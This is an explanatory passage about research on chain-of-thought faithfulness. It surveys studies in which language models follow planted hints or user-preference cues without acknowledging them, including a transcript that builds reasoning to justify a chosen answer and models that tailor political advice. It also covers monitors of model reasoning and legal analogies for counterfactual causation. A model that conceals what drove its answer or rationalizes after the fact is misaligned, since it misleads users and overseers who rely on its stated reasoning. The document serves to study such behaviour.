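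Dhoot measured how often each model gave the planted wrong answer without mentioning the metadata, then subtracted how often it gave the same answer with no cue. Across the 11 models, the difference was lowest for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B, at 3 percentage points, and was 38 points for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was only moderately likely to follow a cue, but it was the least likely to mention one it had followed. Gemini 3 Flash followed cues most often and was about average at mentioning them. How often a model follows cues is therefore a poor guide to how often it mentions them.

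In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the answer should be A and then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." Transcripts rarely show a constructed route this plainly. A reader who saw only the biology that followed would have had no reason to suspect that it was written to justify D.

The figures for commercial models are hard to interpret because OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, release only a summary of their newest models' reasoning. If GPT-5.5's summary doesn't mention the metadata, the original chain of thought may still have mentioned it, and nobody outside OpenAI can check. The 38 points therefore measure what a user or an outside auditor would miss, and may overstate what the model left out of its chain of thought.

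Open-weight models avoid this difficulty. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, tested 15 of them, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The cues revealed what the user would like to hear. In one scenario, the model advised on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue showed whether the user was liberal or conservative. Some cues plainly summarized the user's views, while others were raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had looked it up itself.

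Under Gema and colleagues' strict standard, the reasoning had to state an intention to tailor the answer to the preference. All 15 models met this standard less often when they had to infer the preference. They also met it less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The drop with tools matters for AI agents, which collect much of their information that way.

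Part of the gap may come from coincidence. The answers matched the user's preference in only 43% to 58% of the cases counted, and each issue had just two sides, so some matches probably happened by chance. A model that matched by chance has no tailoring to report. If cues from tools have less influence, chance matches will make up a larger share of the matches there, and the models will seem to disclose the cues that influenced them less often than they do.

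### When the cue is right

Cases where the cue points to the right answer most closely match the problem in *Murray*, because a reader who checks both the answer and the argument may find nothing wrong with either.

Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared correct and wrong cues directly. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles about the order of objects, such as five birds on a branch, and added the same note to each: "### dev note: The correct answer is (A)". The note was correct for the 146 puzzles whose answer was A and wrong for the other 299.

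R1's reasoning mentioned the note in 94.6% of the puzzles where it was wrong (283 of 299), but in only 1.4% of those where it was correct (2 of 146). With a milder cue, in which the user said they thought the answer was (A), the rates were 29.8% and 4%.

These percentages cover every response, whether or not the cue changed the answer, so they don't show that R1 admits to bad cues and hides good ones. R1 had solved 444 of the 445 puzzles without any cue, so the correct notes had almost no answers to change. In the terms used earlier, nearly all of the runs with correct notes were aligned, and a model that works out the answer and ignores a note agreeing with it has little to disclose. In most of the 283 mentions, R1 noticed that the note contradicted its own solution and kept the solution, rather than admitting that it had followed the cue.

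The wrong note changed R1's answer from the correct one to A in only 31 cases, and R1 mentioned the note in 30 of them. Typically it solved the puzzle correctly, looked for a reading of the clues that would make A true, found none, and answered A anyway, with caveats. R1 would have scored about 97% on the usual measure, which counts only changed answers.

Cornish and Rogers have better evidence that the correct notes affected R1's reasoning. Among puzzles whose answer was A, R1 rechecked its solution or looked for another arrangement that fitted the clues in 62.3% of those without a note and 45.2% of those with the correct note. When the note was wrong, it rechecked almost every time. The correct note therefore seems to have made R1 more likely to stop without checking, and R1 almost never mentioned it. Cornish and Rogers also argue that a model that ignores a cue should say so, but that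 asks too much, since any reasoner ignores many things without comment. The drop in checking is harder to dismiss, because the final text reads as if R1 was satisfied with its own solution.

To test whether models leave out correct cues that changed their answers, researchers need questions that the models usually get wrong. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, on 100 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The answers are numbers, so a model is unlikely to guess the right one.

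GPT-4o gave 17 correct answers without a cue and 68 when the prompt included the correct answer in a line marked as restricted data. It acknowledged the line in 3 of its 96 usable responses. Even if all three of those were newly correct, about 50 other newly correct answers came without an acknowledgment. When the prompt attributed the correct answer to a professor instead, GPT-4o got 46 right and acknowledged the professor in 4 responses. With the same cue, Gemini 2 Flash went from 50 right to 67 and never acknowledged the professor. Both models had instructions to set out their steps thoroughly, so they had to write some reasoning that led to a number they had apparently copied.

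The form of the cue made a large difference. When Marioriyad and colleagues gave Gemini an arithmetic expression equal to the correct answer, rather than the answer itself, it acknowledged the cue in 78% of responses. A model can copy a bare number without comment, but it may need to write out an expression to evaluate it. The expressions also helped much less, raising Gemini's accuracy by only about 7 percentage points, so Gemini must often have acknowledged a cue that hadn't changed its answer.

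The July 2026 replication of the Anthropic test made the widest comparison, covering ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight ones. The researchers counted a case only if the model's answer without the cue differed from the cued option. So correct cues could count only on questions the model had got wrong without them, which left some models with fewer than 20 usable questions from each exam. The models followed correct cues more often than wrong ones, but all thirty acknowledged correct cues less often, by a median of 34 percentage points.

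The test could produce a gap like this even if models didn't leave out correct cues more often than incorrect ones, because the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the cue, and sound reasoning can look as though it didn't need one. When the researchers instead counted any mention of the cue, the median gap fell to 21 points, but every model still had a gap.

The other feature is chance, since a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right on a second try even without a cue. When asked again without the cue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected about 15% of its wrong answers and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. If a correct cue were present on the second try, the test would count these chance corrections as silent uses of the cue. The researchers therefore asked the model each missed question five times without the cue and dropped every question it ever got right, about 41% of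 the total. The median gap was then 19 points, and it again remained for all thirty models. Five tries can't rule out every chance success, and the judge saw only summaries for many of the models. Still, a gap in the same direction in thirty models is hard to attribute to noise.

Models probably mention wrong cues more often than correct ones because the facts don't support the answer a wrong cue suggests, and mentioning the cue is one of the few ways to justify it, as R1's attempts to make A fit the puzzles show. When the cue is correct, the model can derive the answer from the facts without mentioning the cue. Zaman and Srivastava might call such a derivation incomplete instead of unfaithful, but it still misleads the reader about what led the model to its answer. The 69.7% in *Lie to Me* comes entirely from wrong cues, so it is probably too high for correct ones.

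## Would the model have given the same answer without the cue?

A judge applying the first test in *Murray* has to work out what the agents would have done if they had never entered the warehouse, and can't rerun the events to find out. A researcher studying a language model can come much closer by removing the cue from the input and running the model again. The answers the model then gives are the cue-free baseline. Because those answers vary from run to run, the baseline is a rate, and using it to judge any one answer requires further assumptions.

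### Running the model twice

The simplest test is to ask the model each question once with the cue and once without. Mirtaheri and Belkin did this with three small open-weight models. The cues changed the models' answers most often on common-sense questions and less often on algebra problems.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) also counts only answers that change to the hinted one, but its hints name the correct answer. A model would rarely give a wrong hint's answer without the hint, so anyone could spot reliance on it by checking whether the two matched.

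Like Young, both studies had the models choose the most likely token at every step. This makes the comparison simple, but it hides how close the decision was. A model that barely prefers A to B and a model that would never choose B can both answer A. A trivial change to the prompt might switch the first model's answer to B.

When a model's answers vary from run to run, running each prompt only once can badly mislead. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) collected maths problems that a model had got wrong and asked them again, this time with the user suggesting the correct answer. They kept the runs in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion. When they asked the same problems again without the suggestion, the models solved 59% of them. A model failed two fresh tries in a row on only 25% to 29% of the problems.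 Many of the original failures were therefore partly bad luck, and some of the switches may not have been caused by the suggestion.

In the running example, the model answers B 30% of the time without the tag and 80% of the time with it. If each prompt is run once, the model will answer B only with the tag in 56% of pairs (0.7 × 0.8) and both times in 24%. In another 6%, it will answer B only without the tag, which would make it look as if the tag had steered the model away from B.

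### Running the model many times

The remedy is to run both prompts repeatedly and compare the answer rates. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave exam questions to a version of DeepSeek-R1 with and without a professor's opinion that favoured a wrong option, and ran each prompt 100 times. They counted the opinion as effective on a question if it raised the rate of the wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points, and studied 40 questions that met this threshold. Some questions could meet it by chance. If the true rate were 30% with or without the opinion, 100 runs of each prompt would still show a rise that large about 5% of the time.

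Running a model hundreds of times per question is expensive, so many researchers use far fewer runs. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) used four or eight runs per prompt and dropped any problem on which the cue did not raise the rate. In the running example, where the true rise is 50 points, four runs of each prompt would show no rise about 11% of the time. With 100 runs of each, the measured rise would usually fall between 38 and 62 points.

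### From rates to a single answer

A difference in rates describes only the model's general tendency, but a person who has received one of the cued Bs wants to know about that particular answer. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) connects the two through the probability of necessity (PN), which is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a possible cause, given that both occurred. Here, PN is the chance that a run that had the tag and ended in B would have ended in another answer without the tag.

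Let p₁ be the rate of B with the tag and p₀ the rate without it. If p₁ is at least as large as p₀, then

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁

where "min" means the smaller of the two values. With rates of 0.8 and 0.3, the lower bound is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, and the upper bound is 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 87.5%.

There is a range because nobody sees the same run both with and without the tag. Imagine 100 runs and suppose that each has a definite result either way. Several different mixtures would produce the observed rates:

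| Result of the run | Lowest PN | Results unrelated | Highest PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| B with or without the tag | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| B only with the tag | 50 | 56 | 70 |
| B only without the tag | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Not B either way | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Share of the 80 cued Bs that needed the tag | 62.5% | 70% | 87.5% |

Every column has 80 B answers with the tag and 30 without it, so more runs would not help a researcher tell which column is correct. In the middle column, the run without the tag is independent of the run with it.

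Both bounds assume what Tian and Pearl call exogeneity, which means that the presence of the tag is unrelated to how the model would respond with or without it. A researcher who adds the tag to a fixed question satisfies this assumption by design, but it may fail in records of ordinary use. For example, users might state an opinion mostly on easy questions, which the model would get right anyway.

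An average effect can be a poor guide to individual cases, as Tian and Pearl show with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. From the trial alone, someone might estimate a 12.5% chance that the drug was to blame for a given death. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. Together, the figures imply that every user who died would have lived without the drug, because the patients who were going to die anyway had avoided it. For a language model, it is safest to rerun the exact prompt with and without the cue, since an average over other people's questions may not apply.

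The lower bound is exact if the tag can never turn a B into another answer. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity, and the earlier division of the example into 50 motivated, 30 aligned and 20 resistant runs assumed it. It is plausible for a tag that names B, but not certain. In Cornish and Rogers's logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 rechecked its solution almost every time a note named a wrong answer. Rechecking could correct a run that would otherwise have given the wrong answer the note named.

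Researchers also use the lower bound to grade monitors, which are programs that check a model's reasoning for signs of outside influence. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a monitor's score is the share of cued answers it flags, divided by this lower bound and capped at 1. A monitor that flagged 50 of the 80 cued Bs in the example would score 1, even if 30 of those 50 runs would have ended in B without the cue, because the score depends only on how many runs the monitor flags.

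### Can anyone replay the same run?

A model's randomness comes from computer-generated numbers that can be stored and reused. A researcher might therefore be able to remove the tag, replay the same numbers and see what that run would have produced. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a system that does something close to this, on two models with about 8 billion parameters each. They stored the state of the random number generator at every token, because reusing only the starting seed can put the random numbers out of step when the length of the text changes.

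The result still depends on how the program turns random numbers into tokens. Two programs can choose every token with identical probabilities but differ in what a particular run would have produced from a different prompt. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that experiments measuring how often tokens appear cannot determine which program is right, since both fit those rates perfectly.

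Both groups chose the same rule, known as Gumbel-max. The program adds a random amount to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. An advantage of this rule is that a replay changes the chosen token only if another token has become more likely relative to it. If the program picked token A when the odds were 60 to 40 in A's favour, it will still pick A on a replay at 70 to 30.

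If a model's whole answer were one token, and the tag raised B's probability while lowering that of every other option, this rule would satisfy monotonicity and PN would be exactly 62.5%. Monotonicity isn't guaranteed when a model writes a long chain of thought, because one different word can change the rest of the text, and the run may end in an answer that the tag did not favour. A replay therefore gives one reasonable account of what the run would have done. Another sampling rule could give a different account for the same model, but the bounds hold under any rule.

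### How likely is likely enough?

The U.S. Supreme Court's standard for inevitable discovery is "more likely than not". In the running example, when the model answers B with the tag, the chance that it would have answered B without it is 1 − PN, which is between 12.5% and 37.5%. Even the upper bound is below 50%, so the claim that the model would have answered B anyway fails this standard.

The opposite claim, that the tag was necessary, passes because its probability is at least 62.5%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible for a harm when exposure to a product more than doubled the risk. The formula supports this practice, because PN must be above 50% whenever p₁ is more than twice p₀. The tag exceeds that threshold, multiplying the rate of B by about 2.7.

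Brennan, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nix v. Williams*, wanted prosecutors to meet a stricter standard and prove inevitable discovery by "clear and convincing evidence". He didn't give the standard a percentage. If a reader took it to mean 75%, the reader could not tell from the example's rates whether the tag was necessary, because 75% lies inside the range. At 90%, the claim that the tag was necessary and the claim that it was unnecessary would both fail outright for lack of proof.

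The cue-free rate makes a large difference to all of this. Suppose that the model always answers B in 80% of runs with the tag:

| Rate of B without the tag | Chance that the tag was necessary | Chance of B anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62.5% to 87.5% | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| 50% | 37.5% to 62.5% | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| 70% | 12.5% to 37.5% | 62.5% to 87.5% |

In the middle row, a researcher could run the model a million times and still be unable to say whether the tag was necessary for a particular B, even by the more-likely-than-not standard, unless there were grounds for assuming monotonicity.

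These ranges also leave out sampling error. If the 30% and 80% came from 100 runs each, that error alone could put the lower bound anywhere from about 49% to 73%. With 400 runs of each prompt, the lower bound would stay above 55%. To be confident that the tag was probably necessary, a reader would therefore need more than the 100 runs that Macar and colleagues used.

### What counts as "without the cue"?

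The calculation compares an input that has the tag with one that doesn't. In *Murray*, the U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether that was the right kind of comparison. Marshall thought a judge should ask whether the agents would have come back with a warrant if they had broken in and found nothing. Scalia replied in the opinion's third footnote that this was irrelevant, and that a judge should imagine that the break-in never happened rather than that it turned out differently.

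The two questions can have different answers. Suppose agents have decided to apply for a warrant at five o'clock. At three they break into the warehouse and see the bales, and at five they apply as planned. They would still have applied without the break-in, so Scalia would admit the evidence. But if they had found the warehouse empty, they would probably have dropped the plan, so Marshall would say that the warrant depended on what they saw.

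Scalia is right about what caused this warrant, because the break-in did not change the agents' plan. Marshall's comparison addresses a different problem, the chance to look without penalty, which he thought would tempt officers to search first. He also doubted that a judge could establish what officers had intended beforehand, since supervisors and the officers who start an illegal search may have had different plans.

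For a language model, Scalia's comparison means removing the tag. Marshall's means keeping a tag but changing what it contains. The researcher could leave it empty or make it name another option. An empty warehouse gives agents a strong reason not to apply, whereas an empty tag gives the model little reason to avoid B, so a tag that names C is the closer match. Here are invented rates of B for two questions:

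| Input | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Tag naming B | 80% | 80% |
| No tag | 80% | 30% |
| Empty tag | 80% | 70% |
| Tag naming C | 25% | 65% |

On the first question, removing the tag changes nothing, so by Scalia's comparison the tag had no measurable effect on the answer. But the model stops answering B in most runs when the tag names C, just as the agents would have applied anyway but would have given up if they had seen an empty warehouse. On the second question, removing the tag lowers the rate by 50 points, but an empty tag accounts for 40 of those points and naming B for only 10. Perhaps the model answers differently because the markup makes the question look like part of an exam.

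Removing the tag tests whether it produced this answer, but changing which option it names is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the model where tags are sometimes wrong. Mirtaheri and Belkin wrote a cued prompt for every option of every question, so their data would allow both comparisons. Their categories use only the comparison with the untagged prompt, and they would class most runs on a question like the first one in the table as aligned.

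### An answer the model would have reached anyway

Suppose the model answers B in 95% of runs without the tag and 97% with it. When it answers B with the tag, the chance that it wouldn't have done so without the tag is between about 2% and 5%. A developer could fairly say that the model would almost certainly have answered B anyway. That doesn't show that the model used the derivation it wrote, because the rates could be the same if it had copied B from the tag.

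In a passage that Michigan State University's *Exclusionary Rule* quotes, the majority in *Nix* stressed a "functional similarity" between inevitable discovery and an independent source, since excluding the evidence in either case would leave the police worse off than if they had obeyed the law. That is a reason to treat the two alike when deciding what a jury may see, but they are still different events. Brennan accepted both doctrines but wanted stronger proof for inevitable discovery because, he wrote, it rests on a hypothetical finding, while an independent source requires a finding about what actually occurred.

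A cue-free rate of 95% is reassuring to a user who needs only the answer to this one question. It is less help to a user who plans to rely on the stated reasoning, such as a doctor who wants to apply it to the next patient. One way to test whether the model copied its answer from the cue is to change a fact in the question so that the correct answer becomes C, while leaving the tag that names B. A model that was working from the facts should usually switch to C, while one that was copying will tend to stay with B. The result directly shows only how the model behaves on the altered question, and a model may copy on one question and calculate on another.

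### When either cause would have been enough

In the 95% example, the tag and the model's own knowledge may each be enough to produce B. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If a researcher removes the tag, the knowledge still produces B, so the tag seems to have had no effect. The knowledge would also seem to have had no effect if the researcher could remove it and leave the tag, so testing the causes one at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

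*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that this is a routine problem in neural networks, where many parts work at the same time and often do similar jobs. This duplication is evident because engineers can delete much of a trained network with little loss of performance. The paper also discusses preemption, in which one cause acts and a backup would have taken over if the first had not. A researcher who switches off only the backup will see no change, and won't discover the backup without first switching off the main cause.

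The two patterns have close legal parallels. Marshall thought the clearest independent source was a separate investigation that reached the same evidence while shielded from anything the illegal search had found. In that case, both routes reach the evidence. In *Nix*, by contrast, the volunteers' search was only a backup. Police keep records that help a judge tell these situations apart. In a language model, both routes may occur within the same few seconds of computation, and the final answer is B in either case.

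Tian and Pearl's second measure helps to show what the cue-free baseline misses. The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the chance that a run which had no tag and did not end in B would have ended in B with the tag. Its bounds are

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀) ≤ PS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀)

under the same assumption of exogeneity. In the original example, with rates of 80% and 30%, PS is at least 71%. With rates of 97% and 95%, it lies somewhere between 40% and 100%. A tag that was necessary for at most about 5% of the cued Bs might therefore be able to produce B in every run where the model would have failed to get there unaided. A researcher who looked only at necessity would conclude that the tag was harmless.

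To find out how strongly the tag affects the answer, the researcher can first weaken the other cause, for instance by deleting a fact the model needs to work out B. If the rate of B without the tag falls to the level of guessing, and adding the tag brings it back to 97%, the tag can produce B even when the model can't work it out from the facts. The researcher still won't know whether the tag or the facts produced B in an earlier run that had both.

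Removing one cue at a time can also miss the influence of two cues that point to the same answer. Suppose the input contains the metadata tag and a professor's opinion, both naming B, and either would be enough to move the model. If the researcher removes only one, the model still answers B because of the other, so the influence appears only when both are removed. With ten possible cues, there are 1,024 combinations to test, each requiring repeated runs.

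## Does the written reasoning lead to the answer by itself?

Running a model without the cue doesn't show whether its written derivation is enough to produce the answer. When judges review a warrant, they cross out the statements that should not be in the affidavit and read what remains. Researchers can do much the same with a chain of thought, but the result is weaker evidence because the cue can shape the remaining sentences.

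### Crossing out statements in an affidavit

The method comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). A woman told police that a man with a knife had assaulted her at home, and she described his clothes. To get a warrant to search Jerome Franks's apartment, two detectives swore in an affidavit that they had personally spoken to two people at the youth centre where he worked, who said he usually dressed that way. Franks's lawyer said that the detectives had interviewed neither of them, and that anything the two had told another officer was "somewhat different". The Delaware courts refused to hear the witnesses because they held that nobody could challenge the truth of an affidavit once a magistrate had accepted it.

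The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. If a defendant makes a substantial showing that an officer lied in the affidavit or recklessly disregarded the truth, rather than making an innocent mistake, the judge sets the challenged statements aside. The warrant stands if the rest amounts to probable cause. Otherwise the defendant gets a hearing, and if he proves the falsehood there, the court excludes whatever the police found. The Court thought this later check necessary because a magistrate hears only from the police, often has to decide quickly, and doesn't know what might contradict them.

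In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a warrant affidavit still showed probable cause without a true statement that agents had learned unlawfully. James Karo and two other men had ordered 50 gallons of ether, which an informant said they would use to extract cocaine from clothing. Drug agents hid a radio beeper in one of the cans and followed it for months, through several houses and storage lockers, to a house in Taos, New Mexico. They then used the beeper to confirm that the can was still inside, and put this in their affidavit. The Court ruled that monitoring a beeper inside a private home without a warrant was an unlawful search. But the rest of the affidavit described the long pursuit, a pickup truck that drove to the area and left without the ether, and windows open in cold weather, which the Court thought was enough for probable cause.

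The justices also checked where the remaining facts had come from. Removing a tainted statement would achieve little if the others had the same unlawful origin. The agents had missed the men moving the ether out of one storage facility, but picked up the beeper's signal again at another. The signal showed only that the can was somewhere in the building, and the agents found the right locker by smell. Nothing they had learned by monitoring the houses had helped them, so the remaining facts were untainted.

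*Karo* covers only the magistrate's part of what became the *Murray* test. The Court found that the agents could have obtained the warrant without the beeper reading from the house, but it did not decide whether they would have applied for it without that reading.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made an early attempt to do something similar to a model's text. They took a chatbot model with 175 billion parameters, had it reason through eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and edited the reasoning in four ways:

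- They cut it off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They replaced one sentence with a version that contained a mistake, and had the model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole text with rows of dots.
- They had a model reword the text.

The dots gave the model the extra computing time of a longer text but did not improve its accuracy, so extra time did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Reworded text worked about as well as the original, so the benefit also did not come from information in the exact phrasing that a human reader would miss.

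The researchers cut text from the reasoning and added mistakes to it to test whether the answer depended on its content. In one problem about an invented people, 30% own a television, and 24% of the owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning but left the question unchanged, the model used the wrong figure to calculate 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

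The answer depended on the written reasoning far more for some kinds of question than for others. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, and the model could already answer most of those without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from either result, because a model may settle on its answer early and still describe its reasons accurately, or may depend on written reasoning that leaves out something important.

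Another method changes the model instead of the text. As Zaman and Srivastava describe it, the researcher trains the model to "unlearn" a single reasoning step while changing its other behaviour as little as possible. The model then answers the question without writing any reasoning. If its answer changes, the researcher concludes that it had relied on that step. This is a stronger intervention than judges have, because no court can make an officer forget what was in a warehouse. But it works only when the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. It also tests whether the model needed the knowledge in the step, and the model might have used that knowledge without relying on the sentence it wrote.

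Editing the text can also give misleading results. Barez and colleagues point out that deleting or rewording a step may leave text that the model would never have written, so a changed answer may be due to the strangeness of the text rather than the loss of the original step. An unchanged answer can mislead too, because models often have several internal ways to reach an answer. For example, if the line "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from a model's derivation of the square root of 144, the model can still answer 12 from memory. The line was therefore unnecessary, but the model may still have used it in the original run.

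These edits are harder to interpret when the question contains a planted cue, because they all leave the cue in place. If a researcher deletes the whole derivation of B and the model still answers B, the model may be able to answer the question unaided, or it may be copying the answer from the cue. To test whether the written reasoning leads to B by itself, the researcher has to keep the reasoning and remove the cue.

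### Moving the reasoning to a clean prompt

Macar and colleagues did this with the 40 exam questions on which a professor's opinion had made their model more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked by hand one run in which the model gave the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They then followed three steps:

1. Cut the reasoning after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on to the end.
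2. Put each partial text after the same question with the professor's opinion removed, as though the model had written it there.
3. Have the model continue from that point 100 times, and count how often it ends with the professor's answer.

The model gave that answer more often as they transplanted more sentences, and the rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Although the model no longer had access to the professor's opinion, it did not immediately identify a flaw in the transplanted text and stop following it.

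Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". A model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to reconsider. The opinion slightly shifts many of these choices, so there may be no single sentence a reader could identify as the lie. For example, these models often write "Wait" when they begin to reconsider, and the word appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the opinion. This resembles what Cornish and Rogers saw in DeepSeek-R1, which rechecked its work less often when a note gave the correct answer.

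Every transplanted text came from a run that ended in the professor's answer, and its last sentences may simply state that answer. A text that reached the same answer by chance, without the opinion, would probably also lead a model towards it. The rising curves therefore show that the text can lead a model to the answer, but not how much the opinion contributed to that effect. A researcher could find out by also transplanting texts from runs that reached the same answer without the opinion in the prompt. The count of "Wait" is better evidence of the opinion's effect because it covers prompts both with and without the opinion.

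### How much of the effect passes through the text?

In the running example, the model answers B in 30% of runs without the tag and in 80% with it, an effect of 50 percentage points. Suppose the researcher collects the derivations from all the tagged runs, including those that did not end in B, and cuts each one just before it states an answer. The researcher then gives them to the model with the tag removed, and it answers B in 65% of runs. Adding the text has raised the rate from 30% to 65%, so the text accounts for 35 of the 50 points. The other 15 appear only if the tag is also in the prompt when the model chooses its answer.

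Statisticians call this mediation analysis. Zaman and Srivastava used it on language models, with two formulas:

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

Here p is the probability of the cued answer, x is the question without the cue, and x_h is the question with it. The reasoning written without the cue is c, and the reasoning written with it is c_h. Both effects are averages over many questions.

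The indirect effect in the example is 65 − 30, or 35 points. The direct effect needs one more measurement, in which the researcher puts reasoning from untagged runs after the tagged question. Suppose the model then answers B 60% of the time:

| | Reasoning written without the tag | Reasoning written with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Tag not in the input | 30% | 65% |
| Tag in the input | 60% | 80% |

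The direct effect is then 30 points. The two effects add up to 65 points, although the tag raised the rate by only 50, because in some runs either the text or the tag alone would be enough to produce B. If neither ever pushes the model away from B, 20 of the 50 points require the text, 15 require the tag to be visible at the end, and either one is enough for the remaining 15. Saying that "70% of the effect passes through the reasoning" would be correct for the first comparison (35 of 50) but would leave out this overlap.

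In real models, the split depends on the cue. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on three sets of questions, using reasoning that did not acknowledge the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for every combination of model and question set. The direct effect was generally larger when the cue was metadata naming the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when the cue was a pattern of black squares marking an option. Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, behaved differently with metadata. The reasoning it wrote with the cue present made the cued answer less likely once the cue was removed. The tag in the running example is metadata, so 35 points is probably too high for the effect through the text.

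Macar and colleagues estimated a similar split for a less artificial influence. They had a model decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, changing only the name on each résumé. On average, differences in the kinds of sentences the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between stereotypically Black female and White male names. Many of the sentences gave ordinary reasons, such as the candidate being overqualified. This is weaker evidence about cause, because the estimate came from a statistical model instead of a transplant and the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

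### Why the text can't prove its own independence

With the tag removed, the transplanted derivation leads the model to B in 65% of runs. Like the application in *Murray*, it gives considerable support to the conclusion even for a reader who doesn't know about the tainted source. But derivations written without the tag lead to B only 30% of the time, so much of the tagged derivation's persuasive force comes from the tag, which the derivation never mentions.

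Crossing out sentences would not remove this influence. The method in *Franks* removes false statements, and the method in *Karo* removes statements that agents learned unlawfully. A nudged derivation may contain neither. Every fact in it can be true and come from the question or the model's training, even though the tag has affected which facts the model included and which objections it left out. In *Karo*, the justices could also trace each remaining fact to a dated event, such as the day the agents smelled ether at the locker. The model had the tag in its input before it began its derivation, so a researcher could not point to an earlier, untainted origin for any sentence.

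Another difference is that the model can still read the tag when it chooses its final answer. A magistrate has not been in the warehouse, so what the agents saw there can influence the decision to issue a warrant only if someone tells the magistrate about it. The transplant test puts the model in the magistrate's position by removing the tag, but the model was not in that position when it gave the original answer. The 15 points that disappear with the tag are the part of the effect that a reader can't explain from the derivation.

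A low rate of B is therefore easier to interpret than a high one. If the transplanted derivation produced B in only 30% of runs, the same rate as reasoning written without the tag, the researcher could conclude that it did not transmit the tag's influence and does not explain the change of answer. If it produced B in 80% of runs, it would be enough to account for the answer, but the tag might have determined what the model wrote in it.

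### Is a route unfaithful if it omits the cue?

In a December 2025 paper, Zaman and Srivastava replied to researchers who treat an unmentioned cue as proof of unfaithful reasoning. They first repeated the usual test and got the usual result, with their judge finding no acknowledgment of the cue in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. They then applied other tests to those cases.

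Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one small Llama model when black squares were the cue. For the same model, unlearning a single step changed the answer in at least half of the cases where that method could be used. A small Gemma model showed the opposite pattern, with more changes from the dots and fewer from unlearning. So a researcher could call the same text faithful or unfaithful depending on the test. The automated judge was poor at spotting acknowledgments, but the results were similar for texts that contained no words from the cue.

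This shows that text which omits a cue can still affect the answer, but not that the text is a complete account. The dots and unlearning tests measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning, while the cue test checks whether the reasoning includes one known influence. The tagged derivation in the running example could pass the dots and unlearning tests but fail the cue test, and both results would be correct.

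Their other main argument is that an omission may be a matter of limited space, in which case a model that writes several explanations should eventually mention the cue. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept those that gave the cued answer. If n responses remain and m of them acknowledge the cue, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one acknowledgment is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) ÷ C(n, k)

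where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a professor's opinion as the cue, the Gemma model scored close to 0.9 for 16 responses, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With metadata or black squares, extra responses made little difference for the small models. Qwen-3-32B did improve with all three cues, though most with the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava take the difference between cues as a sign that the professor's influence is present throughout but goes unmentioned in many responses. The formula offers a simpler explanation, which is that different acknowledgment rates in single responses could be enough to produce a steep curve for one cue and a flat curve for another. If only 4 of 40 responses acknowledge the cue, a selection of 16 will include at least one of them 88% of the time. If 1 response in 1,000 does, the figure for 16 is under 2%. The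 measure is still useful in practice, because someone checking for a professor's influence could ask for 16 explanations and read them all, though the same check would probably miss a metadata tag in the small models.

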